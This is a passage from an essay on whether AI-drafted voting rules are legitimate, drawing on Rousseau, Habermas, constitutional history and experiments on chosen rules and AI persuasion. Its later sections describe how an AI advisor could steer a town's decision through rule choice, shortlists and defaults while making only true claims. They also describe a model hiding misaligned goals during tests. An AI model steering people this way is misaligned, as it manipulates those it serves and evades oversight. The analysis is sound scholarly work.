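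Unlike these researchers, the town with the stadium site asked its advisor only for a fair way to decide, without specifying an objective, a model of what residents care about or a threshold for fairness. Those choices have to be made before any rule can be identified as best, and the residents left them to the AI. An and Du list who chooses the mix of axioms and their weights as another open problem, and ask how people could see and contest the choice. The residents could do part of this by asking the advisor to state its objective and then asking which rule it would recommend under a different one.

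## Whether it matters that the people did not write the rules themselves

Suppose the residents vote in a referendum to use the Borda count for choosing the stadium site. Their vote gave the rule its force, but an AI chose it, worded it and decided how many points each place would earn. Whether the rule is the residents' own depends on what it takes for a people to author its laws, which philosophers debated long before AI could draft rules.

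### Rousseau's lawgiver

Jean-Jacques Rousseau defended outside drafters in *The Social Contract* (1762, book 2, chapter 7), where he described a lawgiver who designs a people's basic laws but takes no part in ruling them. The ideal lawgiver would understand every human passion without feeling any, and would care about the people's happiness even though his own did not depend on them. Rousseau remarked that it would take gods to give laws to human beings.

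Rousseau wanted an outsider to write the laws because he feared that a ruler who wrote them could suit himself and make his injustices permanent. He therefore admired the story that Lycurgus gave up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws. He also noted that many Greek cities had asked foreigners to draft their laws, and that his native Geneva had benefited from the work of the Frenchman John Calvin.

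The lawgiver can propose laws, but only the people can adopt them. Rousseau held that people can be bound only by the general will, roughly what citizens want as members of a community with a common good. He thought nobody could be sure that one person's draft matched the general will until the people had voted on it freely, and that they couldn't give away their right to vote on laws even if they wanted to.

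But the people may be unable to judge the draft. They learn to value good laws partly by living under them, so a people that has never had any may not recognise them. The lawgiver can't force them to agree, and they can't follow his reasoning. Rousseau wrote that past lawgivers got round this by claiming that their laws came from the gods, which could "persuade without convincing". He saw that a fraud could do the same, since anyone can carve stone tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He answered that a fraud's work soon collapses, while lasting laws prove the greatness of their author, but this is little help to people who have to vote before they can see whether the laws last.

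An AI advisor fits much of Rousseau's description of the lawgiver. It has no house near the stadium and no vote, and it has learned about human passions from an enormous amount of writing. It may also persuade people as the lawgiver does, since residents may vote for its rule because of its reputation. Unlike an oracle, it can explain the Borda count in terms that most residents could follow. But a yes vote doesn't show whether a resident was convinced by the explanation or only persuaded by the belief that the machine is cleverer than they are.

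### What authorship requires

Rousseau was willing to call people a law's authors even when somebody else had written it. He quotes the commission that drafted Rome's early laws as telling the Romans to author the laws themselves, by which it meant that they should vote on them.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas seems to require more than adoption. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argues that the people bound by law must be able to understand themselves as its authors. His test is whether all citizens could assent to a law in a legally organised process of discussion and lawmaking. Citizens do not have to draft the law themselves. Hardly any modern law would meet that requirement, because civil servants write most statutes and most citizens never read them. Assent is part of adopting a law, but the discussion comes earlier, while people are still working out what to propose.

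Suppose one town publishes an AI's rule and holds a yes-or-no vote on it the next month. In another town, the residents first argue about whether broad acceptability should count for more than strong support. They tell the AI what they decided, send its draft back with objections, and vote on the revised version. An AI wrote every word of both rules, but the second town's residents have a stronger claim to authorship on Habermas's account because only they shaped their rule.

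Drafting rules may still be valuable because people can learn from it. In *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas*, Rockenbach and Wolff (2016) had 24 economics students write rules for a game in which players contribute to a common fund. The students worked in groups of four during two seminars of 70 days each. They could invent almost any rule. They saw how other players did under their rules and revised them three times. In the first round of rules, every group punished players or redistributed their points according to how they had behaved. By the last round, only half the groups did, and none used punishment without redistribution. If a town takes a finished draft from an AI, its residents miss the chance to change their minds in this way.

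The American legal theorist Frank Michelman raised another problem, which applies to human drafters as much as to machines. A people that wants to make its own constitution by voting needs rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. If it must make those rules too, it needs an earlier vote, which needs its own rules, and so on without end. Suppose 45 of the town's residents want the Borda count, 35 want a runoff, and 20 want plurality voting but prefer a runoff to the Borda count. A plurality vote would choose the Borda count, with 45 votes, but a runoff vote would choose the runoff, by 55 to 45. No community can write all its rules from the beginning, so the fact that part of an AI's rule came from elsewhere can't be a decisive objection to it.

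Most people never get to adopt the constitution they live under, either. In "Constitutional Authorship" (1998), Michelman argued that today's citizens can regard the framers as their own only to the extent that they judge the framers were on the right track. If he is right, the text's merits matter more than any family connection with its writers, and citizens could come to regard a foreigner's text as their own in the same way. Habermas replied that a constitution is an unfinished project, which each generation carries on by interpreting and amending it. On his view, a town that could never change a rule its AI proposed would have lost something, even if it had adopted the rule freely.

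### A constitution from an occupying army

Japan's constitution is a test of whether foreign drafting is itself the problem. In February 1946 the staff of Douglas MacArthur, the American general in charge of the occupation, judged the Japanese government's proposals too conservative and wrote their own draft in about a week. His aides gave the draft to Japanese ministers and warned that he might take it directly to the public if they refused it.

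Japanese officials then reworked the text with the Americans and restored a second chamber of parliament. In April, voters elected a new House of Representatives in the first general election open to women. The House made further changes, including a right to a minimum standard of living that Socialist members proposed, and passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8. It took effect in May 1947. Its preamble begins "We, the Japanese people", though the occupation's censors forbade the press to say that Americans had drafted it.

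Rousseau would have objected that the drafters had command over the people as well as over the laws, which is what he wanted to prevent. He would also have objected that the parliament's vote was hardly free, since a defeated country under military occupation could not safely refuse. This pressure seems more important than the foreign authorship. If Japanese officials had written the same text under the same threats, the vote would have been no freer. If MacArthur's staff had sent their draft to an independent parliament as unsolicited advice, parliament could have accepted or rejected any part of it.

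Many Japanese conservatives object to the foreign authorship and call the document an imposed constitution. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the time since 1955, has wanted to revise it from the start. Yet the text went unamended for more than 75 years. This is limited evidence of approval, because an amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber and a majority in a referendum. But parties open to revision have at times held two-thirds of both chambers without agreeing on an amendment, and many citizens defend the clause renouncing war as a national achievement. Later generations can apparently come to accept a text as their own even if both its drafting and its adoption were badly flawed. They can also go on resenting it, and people in Japan still disagree about the constitution after eight decades.

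### A proposal from ordinary citizens

The Canadian province of British Columbia did nearly the reverse in 2004, when it asked a citizens' assembly to review its electoral system and promised a referendum on any change the assembly proposed. The assembly had 160 members chosen by lot: a man and a woman from each of 79 electoral districts, and two Indigenous members. They studied voting systems, held public hearings and deliberated for most of a year. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend a form of the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates for several seats at once.

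In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the proposal, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. The province's rules required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. Drafting by ordinary people therefore did not make the proposal binding, even with most voters behind it. The province had about four million people, and nearly all of them had the proposal written for them by others.

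The political scientists Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and their colleagues surveyed voters to find out whether the assembly's authorship had helped. Many people knew little about the assembly or its proposal, but those who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. Some seemed to trust its members as ordinary people like themselves, and others because the members had studied the subject and had no legislative seats to protect. An AI could perhaps earn trust for its knowledge and disinterest, but it couldn't earn trust as an ordinary British Columbian.

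Surveys like these can't show that knowing about the assembly changed anyone's vote, since people who already wanted reform may have read more about it. Later referendums also suggest that citizen authorship has a limited effect on support. In 2007 Ontario voted on a proposal from a similar assembly, and 37 per cent supported it. In 2009 British Columbia voted again on its own assembly's system, and support fell to 39 per cent. The authors were the same as in 2005, although fewer voters may have remembered them.

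### The same rule, chosen or imposed

In both Japan and British Columbia, the effect of authorship is hard to separate from other influences. In a laboratory, researchers can keep a rule the same and change only how people come to live under it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) put 276 students into groups of four. In each round, a student met one other member of the group, and each chose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10.

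After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine in force, a student does best by making the same choice she expects her partner to make, so the fine works only if people expect others to respond to it. A computer randomly determined whether a group's vote counted and, if it didn't, whether the fine applied. The students learned whether their votes had counted, then played on. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round when the fine was in force.

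| Students | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 50% |
| Had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Had voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |

The top row exaggerates the effect of voting, because groups that chose the fine had more members who wanted it, and those members were more cooperative anyway. The other rows avoid this by comparing people who voted the same way. Among those who voted for the fine, the group's choosing it raised cooperation by 24 percentage points. Among those who voted against it, the group's choice made no difference at first. Their cooperation rose for a few rounds later, partly because they were meeting more cooperative partners. This is discouraging for a town that hopes holding a vote will help the losing side accept a rule.

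Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, later checked the result by weighting supporters and opponents of the fine by their shares of all the voters. On the figures in the table, this lowers cooperation under the chosen fine from 72 to about 63 per cent, still well above 50. But in a second experiment, in which participants added up two-digit numbers, they solved no more sums under a payment scheme their group had chosen than under the same scheme imposed by a computer. Nobody's pay in that task depended on what others did. Voting may therefore help mainly where people need to know that others will go along, as when a town has to live with a contested result.

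A vote by everyone may not be necessary. *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* describes a similar game with 280 participants in Hamburg, in which one member of each group chose whether to introduce the fine. Some groups elected this leader, and others had one chosen by lot. A rule chosen by the leader led to more cooperation than the same rule chosen by a computer, but only if the group had elected the leader. In the first round under the fine, the difference was 16.6 percentage points with an elected leader and 0.5 points with one chosen by lot. The larger figure comes from only 20 groups and is statistically weak by itself, though the pattern continued in later rounds. In this experiment, people who had not wanted the fine responded most, so the experiments conflict on whether choosing a rule wins over its opponents.

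The benefit also does not seem to pass to people who come later. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, divided 300 participants into two generations. Each player had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund. The rule took 4 points from anyone who contributed less than everything, but a selfish player still did 6 points better by keeping all 20 than by contributing them all. The first generation contributed more if it had voted for this rule than if a random draw had imposed it. The next generation inherited the rule and knew how it had come about, but contributed no more when its predecessors had voted for the rule than when the draw had imposed it. But when the first generation had voted the rule down, its successors contributed less than groups that lacked the rule because of a random draw.

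People may also value having a say mainly because it helps them get the outcomes they want. In *Outcomes or participation?* (2024), Engel, Mittone and Morreale had participants earn money and then pay a tax that went to organisations on a list. Participants were willing to spend some of their earnings for a say in who received the tax, and they paid more of the tax when they had one. But most expected a vote to favour recipients they liked. In a conceptual paper, *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Engel concludes that the participants wanted a say as a means to a good outcome. If so, residents who expected an AI's rule to serve them well might not greatly mind having had no part in writing it.

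Other evidence suggests the practical benefit is smaller. Marcin, Robalo and Tausch studied groups in which an outsider could punish people who didn't cooperate. Players responded more strongly to punishment if they had chosen the arrangement themselves. But imposed punishers were stricter, and groups with them did about as well overall. Outside the laboratory, *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports that participatory budgeting durably improved participants' view of their government's legitimacy without increasing tax compliance overall. Compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among others.

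None of these experiments on chosen rules varied who drafted them. Researchers wrote the fines, the payment schemes and the tax, and the participants knew this. Choosing a rule therefore increased cooperation even when an outsider had written it, which is encouraging for a town with an AI's draft. But the experiments don't show how much more people would have cooperated under a rule of their own. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a study by Pranab Bardhan in which farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had crafted themselves. However, farmers who can agree on rules may also be better at keeping them, so the difference may not come from having written the rules.

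A direct test would let two sets of groups vote in the same rule, drafted by the members in one set and by an outsider in the other. It wouldn't establish how people treat a rule they know came from a machine. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports a compliance experiment on that separate question.

### An ordinance by ChatGPT

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed a law without knowing that an AI had drafted it. The councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters, and he presented the result to his 35 colleagues as an ordinary bill. The law took effect on 23 November, and Rosário revealed its origin only afterwards. He told the Associated Press that the council would not even have voted on the bill if he had told them earlier.

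Despite the secrecy, the councillors had the power to pass the ordinance, had its text in front of them, and could have amended or rejected it. An ordinance about water meters is also fairly easy to understand. A councillor who thought that residents shouldn't pay for stolen meters had as good a reason to support it after the announcement as before. Once the councillors knew, they could also have repealed it.

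But the councillors had lost the chance to decide how carefully to check the bill. A councillor who reads a colleague's bill may assume that he had a reason for each clause and considered how it would fit with existing law. If she had known that a chatbot wrote it, she might have asked what Rosário had requested and whether a lawyer had looked at the answer. Perhaps the council would have rejected the bill out of prejudice, as he feared, but it was up to the councillors to decide whether the bill's origin mattered, and he made that decision for them. He can't easily claim that they consented to an AI's draft when he concealed its origin because he expected them to refuse.

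The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that people accept power as rightful partly because they can see which institution made the rules and how to challenge them. He warns that without reasons, identifiable authorship and a real chance of reconsideration, algorithmic government becomes "governance by no one". The Porto Alegre bill did have an identifiable sponsor whom voters could remove, but they could not see how much of it he had thought through. The drafters in occupied Japan were also hidden from the public, though many Japanese politicians knew who they were.

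Similar secrecy about a voting rule would do more damage. Residents can read an ordinance on water meters and see who gains, but they can't learn from the text of the Borda count that the nature reserve would have won under plurality, or that an AI considered both rules and picked one.

### What an AI drafter lacks

Even a draft openly labelled as an AI's work may seem wrong, because the AI doesn't belong to the community, won't suffer if the rule fails, and can't be voted out.

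Membership could matter because members know things an outsider may not, such as that two of the town's neighbourhoods have distrusted each other since a school closed. But residents can tell an AI about that, and it may hear from more of them than a committee would. They can't make the AI subject to the rule as a member is. A resident who proposes the Borda count is offering to be bound by it along with everyone else, so her proposal is also a kind of promise, which an AI's is not. It is uncertain how much this affects people's willingness to cooperate. In the Hamburg experiment, group members chosen by lot to lead played under the rule they had picked, but cooperation rose no more when they chose the fine than when a computer did.

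The argument from consequences is that people take more care with rules they will have to live under. The person in Rawls's example cuts the cake fairly because she gets the last slice. If she could choose first, she would have a reason to cut it unfairly. Having a stake makes a drafter fair only if her interest is tied to everyone else's, and nothing in the stadium dispute ties them. A resident who wants the reserve, and knows that it has the most first-place supporters, has a reason to recommend plurality voting. An AI with no use for a reserve or a bike park doesn't have that reason, which is the best argument for asking it to recommend a voting rule.

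Rousseau wanted a drafter whose happiness didn't depend on the people but who cared about theirs. Having no stake removes a motive to cheat but doesn't give the drafter a motive to be careful. Rockenbach and Wolff gave their students one by tying much of their grades to how well other players did under the rules. Training might do something comparable for an AI, and Koster's network did learn to win the votes of players in a game where it had no money at stake. But whoever trains the AI then decides what it will pursue. Even if the AI has no interests of its own, its developer may have many, and may have customers who care what the town builds.

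A drafter can also have moral leanings without having anything to gain. Engel describes tests of four language models on dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. All four chose the sacrifice more often than human respondents did when it meant pulling a lever. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or letting a patient die, three were still willing, but the fourth was very reluctant. Telling the models which moral theory to follow changed some answers a lot and others hardly at all. The models had no stake in any of these choices, so lack of a stake removes only one source of bias, and a town could get a different rule by asking a different model.

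Accountability is the hardest thing to replace. A consultant who gives a town a bad voting rule may lose her reputation and her next contract, and the town might sue her. As far as anyone knows, the residents can't do anything to an AI that it would mind. They might have a claim against the company that sells it, but the company can say that it made a suggestion that the town chose to use. That leaves the councillors who adopted the rule. They can answer for it only if they treat the decision as their own instead of defending it as the AI's recommendation, since the AI can't take responsibility for it.

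Answering for a rule also includes explaining it later, when it turns out to have a gap. Members of a citizens' assembly could say what they had meant, but if an AI model drafted the rule, the company may have withdrawn it years before, and a replacement model could provide only a guess. Human drafters can disappear too. According to Plutarch, Lycurgus made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he came back from Delphi, and then starved himself to death so that he never would. The Spartans could no longer question him, and their oath barred them from changing his laws. A town can do without its drafter as long as it keeps the power to amend the rule. Residents who understood less of the rule when they adopted it will need that power more.

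## How an advisor can steer an outcome through the procedure it proposes

Residents can repeal a rule that has served them badly, but first they have to notice that it has. An advisor with a favourite use for the stadium site could recommend a fair rule, describe it truthfully, and still get its favourite chosen. It would take four steps:

1. The advisor forecasts how the residents will rank the options.
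2. It works out which option would win under each rule that informed people regard as fair.
3. It recommends a rule under which its favourite wins.
4. It defends that rule with true arguments and leaves out the true arguments against it.

### Five truthful recommendations

Malkevitch's 55 ballots give such an advisor plenty of room, since five respectable rules produce five different winners.

| Advisor's favourite | Rule it recommends | True argument it gives | True fact it leaves out |
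|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserve | Plurality | Everyone has one vote and anyone can check the count | 37 of the 55 residents rank the winner last |
| Bike park | Runoff | The winner needs a majority in the final round | 39 residents prefer housing to the winner |
| Housing | Successive elimination | Backing an unpopular option doesn't waste a vote | 43 residents prefer the playing fields to the winner |
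| Playing fields | Borda count | The count uses everyone's full ranking | 28 residents prefer the garden to the winner |
| Garden | Pairwise comparison | No majority prefers another option to the winner | Only six residents put the winner first |

The advisor can make all of these arguments without mentioning a land use. A resident who read up on voting theory would find that serious people make the same arguments, and would find no false statement among them.

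A clerk with a spreadsheet could do the calculation, so the advisor is limited mainly by the accuracy of its forecast. Suppose it recommends a runoff to help the bike park, but two of the bike park's supporters rank housing first and the bike park second. Housing then reaches the runoff and wins, and with those ballots the bike park would lose under any of the five rules. A careful advisor would therefore simulate many plausible sets of ballots and recommend the rule under which its favourite wins most often. This improves the favourite's chances, but it could still lose.

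The choice of rule also affects whether anyone can discover the steering. If the residents rank all five uses, a suspicious resident can recount the ballots under other rules. An advisor that favoured the reserve would propose plurality, and it would be the hardest of the five to catch because plurality ballots record only first choices and nobody could recount them this way.

### Shortlists, defaults and wording

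An advisor can also steer the result under a rule that nobody disputes. Suppose it recommends a simple majority vote between two finalists, and the town lets it draw up the shortlist. On the 55 ballots, each use beats every use listed after it in this order: garden, playing fields, housing, bike park, reserve. The advisor can therefore make any use except the reserve win by pairing it with one lower in the order. It could defend the shortlist on grounds of cost or planning law, and nobody could fault the vote itself.

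An advisor can still steer the outcome when it offers the residents a choice of rules. If it offers plurality, a runoff and the Borda count, the garden loses whichever they choose. The residents may well feel more responsible for the result than if the advisor had offered only one rule.

Defaults are less conspicuous. A Borda ballot might require residents to rank all five uses, or it might let them stop early and give the unranked uses no points. If the reserve's 18 supporters stopped after their first choice, the playing fields would lose 54 points and the garden 36, and the bike park would beat the garden by 101 points to 98. An advisor could defend either form, since requiring a full ranking collects more information and allowing a partial one spares people from ranking things they know nothing about.

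Lotteries, assemblies and veil-of-ignorance designs also have settings of this kind, such as what counts as a separate option, how wide the quotas are and which groups the designer includes. No single setting has to matter much. If an option has a 40 per cent chance of winning and each of five settings raises its odds by a fifth, its chance rises to about 62 per cent, although a critic who examined any one setting might reasonably call it trivial.

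The advisor also has to explain its proposal. It can say that the Borda count rewards compromise, or that it lets second choices defeat first choices. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them may still sway people, as the results with neutral labels in Weidinger and colleagues' veil experiments suggest.

### How much the advisor's leanings could matter

One way to measure an advisor's influence is the chance that the outcome would have been different if its leanings had been different. Suppose an advisor with a perfect forecast favours the garden, and the residents have a 60 per cent chance of adopting the voting rule it proposes and otherwise use plurality. If it had favoured housing instead, the result would have changed whenever they adopted its proposal, so its influence is 60 per cent. With only two options and majority rule, choosing the voting rule gives it no influence.

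This definition is only illustrative. The result depends on which leanings one compares, and nobody can rerun the town's decision with a different advisor. The definition also counts open persuasion and hidden influence equally, although people usually object more to hidden influence.

Researchers can, however, give the same preferences to different AI models. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each case had two people who rated five options and wanted a joint recommendation. Du compared the models' choices with two rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither person is very unhappy. In one case the ratings were as follows:

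| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, 10, but the first user rates it 1. Option D has a total of 8, with a 4 from each user. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D, and each gave a true reason for its choice.

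Du tested 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. With the film ratings, Qwen chose the option with the highest total in 86.0 per cent of cases, while Claude did so in 40.5 per cent. The two models must therefore have disagreed in at least 45.5 per cent of those cases. This suggests that the choice of advisor can matter a great deal, though Du selected these cases because the rules conflicted. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use, so the differences don't come from arithmetic errors.

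The users' instructions mattered even more. If users said that the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost never picked an option in these cases, and instead explained the alternatives and asked. If users didn't say whether the model should decide, the models recommended one option at least 93 per cent of the time. The town didn't say who should settle the underlying value question, so a model might recommend one option to it too.

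Du's models had nothing to gain from either option. When asked again in identical words, a model changed its choice in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, and Du warns against treating the results as stable policies. The results show that models differ, but not that any model was steering towards an outcome it preferred. Mathematical work has shown that deliberate steering by choice of rule is possible, but no test has come to light in which an AI with a stake in the outcome chose a voting rule or the order of votes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) comes close, but it tests whether models cast strategic ballots under a rule that someone else has chosen. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) studies how biased AI search affects people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting.

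### Three sources of influence

The AI might have an aim of its own. Some researchers worry that training could produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and that it would hide this during tests. If such an advisor favored nature reserves, it might recommend plurality voting in one town and the Borda count in the next, depending on which helped the reserve. It would have a good argument each time. Only someone who compared many towns would be likely to see the pattern.

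An AI can also absorb leanings in training without aiming at any outcome. For example, if its training text contains more praise for compromise than for strong minority support, it may see the Borda count as the obvious choice everywhere. That would help broadly acceptable options in every town, whatever they were. Leanings about outcomes can arise in the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger language models lean slightly to the left on average.

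In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested how such leanings affect readers. People who read an AI's ordinary summary of a historical event gave slightly more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's text, even though nobody had asked the AI to persuade readers. The averages were 3.57 and 3.47 on a scale where higher meant more liberal. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Karell says that the effect occurs even when the information is accurate, and that it is modest but could build up with frequent use.

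The third source is the developer that trains the AI or the operator that deploys it. A company with housing clients could instruct its chatbot to favour housing and wouldn't have to explain how. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful decisions without instructions on tactics. Politicians may also pressure developers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* criticises chatbots' past liberal slant and warns that pressure to make them more conservative would also undermine trust.

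Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect of an operator's instructions. In their experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
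| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6 per cent of participants reported noticing any bias. People may be more careful when settling a land dispute than when choosing a free e-book, because more is at stake. But a reader knows what kind of book she likes, while many residents have no view on voting rules before the advisor gives them one.

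### Slanted advice and persuasion

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The chatbot was neutral, liberal or conservative, and the researchers didn't tell participants which.

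Participants moved their budgets towards the chatbot's political views even when they did not share them. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as safety or equality. An advisor that recommends a voting rule can steer people in the same way by emphasising simplicity or compromise.

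About 54 per cent of those who had a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them from its influence, though the comparison was too small to rule out some protection. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and measured only immediate effects.

Research on writing assistants supports this. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found that an assistant configured to favour one side shifted the opinions of people who wrote with it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Telling participants about the bias, whether before or after the task, did not reduce the shift.

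Newer models are also better persuaders than most people the town could hire to argue back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

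If those figures applied to a voting rule that 40 residents supported and 60 opposed, about 69 would support it after talking to the AI, assuming that no supporter changed sides. The figures may not apply, since the participants had agreed to take part in paid studies and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. But the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and few people know much about voting rules.

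The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An advisor that steers by choosing the rule could make only accurate claims, as the table of five recommendations shows, so fact-checking wouldn't expose it.

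Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about opinions but less so about procedures, because a rule that residents adopt in the week after the conversation stays in force until somebody repeals it.

Telling people that an AI wrote the advice may not weaken its effect either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was about one point smaller with the AI label than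 with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and almost the same as with no label.

The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views. They collected the data in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then. Residents are still entitled to know who drafted their rule, as the councillors in Porto Alegre were. But the label shows only who the author is, not that the nature reserve would have won under plurality, which its supporters would most want to know.

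### Which kinds of influence damage legitimacy

Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) offers a way to tell these influences apart. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) summarises Pettit's test for domination as whether anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily with others, whether or not they use it. A servant whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is not free in this sense, because the master could stop him at any time. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including covertly fixing an agenda.

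On this view, a developer that can secretly change which rules its AI recommends dominates the towns that rely on the AI. Even if the developer has no interest in stadiums and never uses that power, the residents depend on its goodwill. An AI with its own aims would put them in the same position, if an AI can be an agent in Pettit's sense.

Leanings that an AI has absorbed in training are different, because they don't subject the residents to anyone's will. Similarly, if a town tosses a coin that nobody knows is bent, the result is unfair to one side, but nobody has dominated that side. The losers can still object on Christiano's grounds of equality, since the procedure didn't give their views an equal chance. If the developer discovers the leaning and could correct it but decides not to, the developer has control over the result, and the losers can also object to domination.

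An advisor's absorbed leaning may therefore influence many outcomes without domination, while a developer's unused power over the advisor is domination even though it changes no outcomes. The leaning is worse if the concern is how often the side that should have won loses. But if legitimacy depends on people governing themselves, the unused power is a serious problem even if every result so far has been fair. Domination is the more fundamental objection to an advisor, because a town that corrects a known bias still depends on a company that could introduce a new one, and it can't easily end that dependence.

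The residents' right to refuse a proposal weakens the charge of steering but doesn't remove it. They decide whether to adopt the Borda count, but not which considerations the advisor presented or which rules it left out. Refusing also affects the outcome, since the reserve wins if the town falls back on plurality.

### Human experts steer too

A defender of AI advisors can reply that people also steer outcomes through the procedures they propose. In 1985 President François Mitterrand's government replaced France's two-round parliamentary elections with proportional representation, which would limit the losses the Socialists expected in 1986. The right won narrowly anyway and restored the old system. People who draft constitutions often belong to parties that will compete under them, and the consultant a town hires to design an assembly may have strong views on housing.

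That is a good reply to anyone who thinks only machines steer outcomes. It doesn't make steering acceptable, and a town that would object to a consultant's hidden agenda can object to an AI's on the same grounds. The French case also shows that people can resist steering more easily when they know the advisor's interests. Everyone knew which party Mitterrand belonged to, and the opposition could work out who would gain from the change. Residents who ask a chatbot for a fair rule may not know of any interest to look for.

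If 100 towns hire 100 consultants with different politics, the consultants' leanings will partly cancel out, but if all 100 towns consult the same model, a slight bias toward one kind of rule will push every result in the same direction. An AI that has spoken to most of the residents may also predict their votes better than any consultant could.

However, AI advisors are easier to test than human ones. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with different options winning each time, to see whether its advice follows the winner, which nobody can do with a human consultant. Du's study collected 18,000 responses in a similar way. The method would work well for detecting leanings a model has absorbed, but it would be less reliable if the model recognised the test or its operator changed its instructions afterwards.

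### When people can't follow the advisor's reasoning

Rost's main argument concerns AI systems far more capable than the people around them. Rost says theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern understand things about equally well. In Rawls's theory, citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a law. In Pettit's, they must recognise arbitrary interference when it happens, and in Raz's, people who accept an authority must be able to judge its record.

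Existing institutions can function with a limited gap in knowledge between experts and the people who oversee them. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but their staff economists can tell them whether inflation is on target, and legislators can question the bankers and eventually replace them. These checks still work when the bank's reasoning is hard to follow.

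Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI with binding authority over a limited field. People can override it and must renew its mandate regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. Understanding its reasons, holding it to account and contesting its decisions all require people to evaluate it independently, so if they can't, these usual checks fail together. The problem is harder when people couldn't follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost distinguishes this from mere opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI systems might cure.

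This arrangement has structural failures on four of six criteria. Rost thinks better institutions might address two of them, the tendency of the AI's remit to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two need new theory, because no existing account explains how an authority could justify itself to people who can't understand its reasons, or what it would mean for them to control it.

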